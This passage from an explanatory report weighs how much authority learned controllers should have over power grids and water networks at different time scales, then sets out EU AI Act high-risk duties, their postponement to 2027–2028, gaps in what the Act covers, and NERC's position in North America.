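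The comparison also changes with the time available, because a controller replaces different things at different speeds. On the present evidence, a reasonable division would be:

| Time available | What acts today | Authority for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds, as in a voltage cascade | Fixed automatic rules | Propose settings for those rules in advance, for engineers to test and approve |
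| Minutes, as in a slow overload | Operators with contingency software | Take small, reversible actions alone and recommend the rest |
| Hours, as in a falling tank level | Operators and simple pump rules | Run pumps within fixed limits on pressure and storage, while operators can cancel |
| Restoration, at any speed | Operators following plans | Advise only |

The first row is the most debatable, because fixed rules failed in Iberia and a learned controller might have done better. But nobody has shown that one would, and engineers already know how to improve the fixed rules. The case for more authority is strongest for water storage, where a mistake shows in the tank levels hours before customers notice it. The case is weakest for restoration, which the simulated tests leave out and which is rarely tested live.

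### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, and build it to log events automatically. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system. Oversight should suit the risks and the system's autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action.

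These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

It is also unclear which controllers the Act will cover. Its recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. This seems to include a program that trips equipment to prevent damage, but it may exclude a learned controller that runs the pumps every day, even though that controller's mistakes could do just as much harm. The Act may also not cover storm drains, because it lists the supply of water but not its removal.

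In North America, NERC appears to have no reliability standard specifically for learned controllers. Its general standards apply whatever software a utility uses, so the utility remains responsible for keeping the grid within its limits, and certified operators must staff the control room. The 2025 alert covers the models and settings of inverter-based resources, which any grid simulator used for training will need, but it doesn't cover how to test the controller. NERC expects the replies to the alert to inform future mandatory standards on connecting plants to the grid. Its authority covers only the bulk electricity system, so none of this applies to water networks.
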